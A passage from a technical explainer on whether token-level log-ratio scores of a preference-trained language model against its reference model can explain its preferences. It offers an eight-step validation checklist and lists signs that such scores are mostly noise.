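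Some of this follows from the softmax. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.99, raising its logit by 1 increases its log-ratio by only 0.006. At a reference probability of 0.5, the same change increases it by 0.380. Random changes to the logits would therefore produce larger scores where the reference model is uncertain, but so would real learning, because several tokens are plausible there. Steady improvement also adds to the variance just as noise does, so the correlation can't show what share of the scores is wrong. But a list of the largest log-ratios will tend to favour uncertain positions even if the policy has learned nothing useful there.

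### Checking token scores in practice

Anyone who wants to use token log-ratios to explain a preference can check them as follows:

1. Run the trained policy and the exact reference model from its training on the same tokens. Record $\beta h_t$ for each token, along with the reference model's probability for the token and its entropy at that position. Changing β rescales the scores but not their order.
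2. Add up the scores of complete responses and measure how often the total ranks held-out pairs correctly. If the result is close to 50%, there is little reason to trust the individual terms.
3. Compare alternatives after the same prefix. For an optimal policy, the difference between two tokens' scaled log-ratios is the difference in the reward that each makes available, now and later. In the salary example, this comparison recovers the full gap of 1, whereas the score of "38" alone is 0.045.
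4. Add up scores over words, phrases or reasoning steps before comparing them. A tokeniser can split one mistake into several pieces, and most of the penalty may fall on the first.
5. Plant known errors, then make harmless changes with similar reference probabilities. Useful scores should fall more for the errors. Where people have marked wrong words or steps, measure how often the lowest scores match their marks.
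6. Repeat the test with the policy's log-probabilities and with the reference model's. If either finds the errors equally well, the log-ratio adds nothing.
7. Train a second model on the same pairs with the verdicts shuffled at random. Whatever structure remains in its scores can't come from the preferences. Other random seeds and late checkpoints show how stable the original scores are.
8. For a few important tokens, have the reference model write many completions from just before and just after the token, and score them with a separate reward model or an answer checker. At the optimum, the scaled log-ratio should match the change in the log-average-exponential of the reward. With a small β this needs many samples.

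The scores may be noise if their size mostly follows the reference model's entropy, if the shuffled model highlights the same tokens, if rankings change between seeds, or if signs flip when a synonym replaces a word. High scores concentrated on punctuation and line breaks also suggest noise where these don't affect the meaning, though in a poem a line break may deserve credit. Nearly equal scores are harder to interpret, because they can come from a weak scorer or from a response that the reference model would have written anyway. Checking alternative tokens at the same prefixes can distinguish these cases. If the reference model would already have written the right words, a good scorer should still give plausible wrong ones much lower scores.
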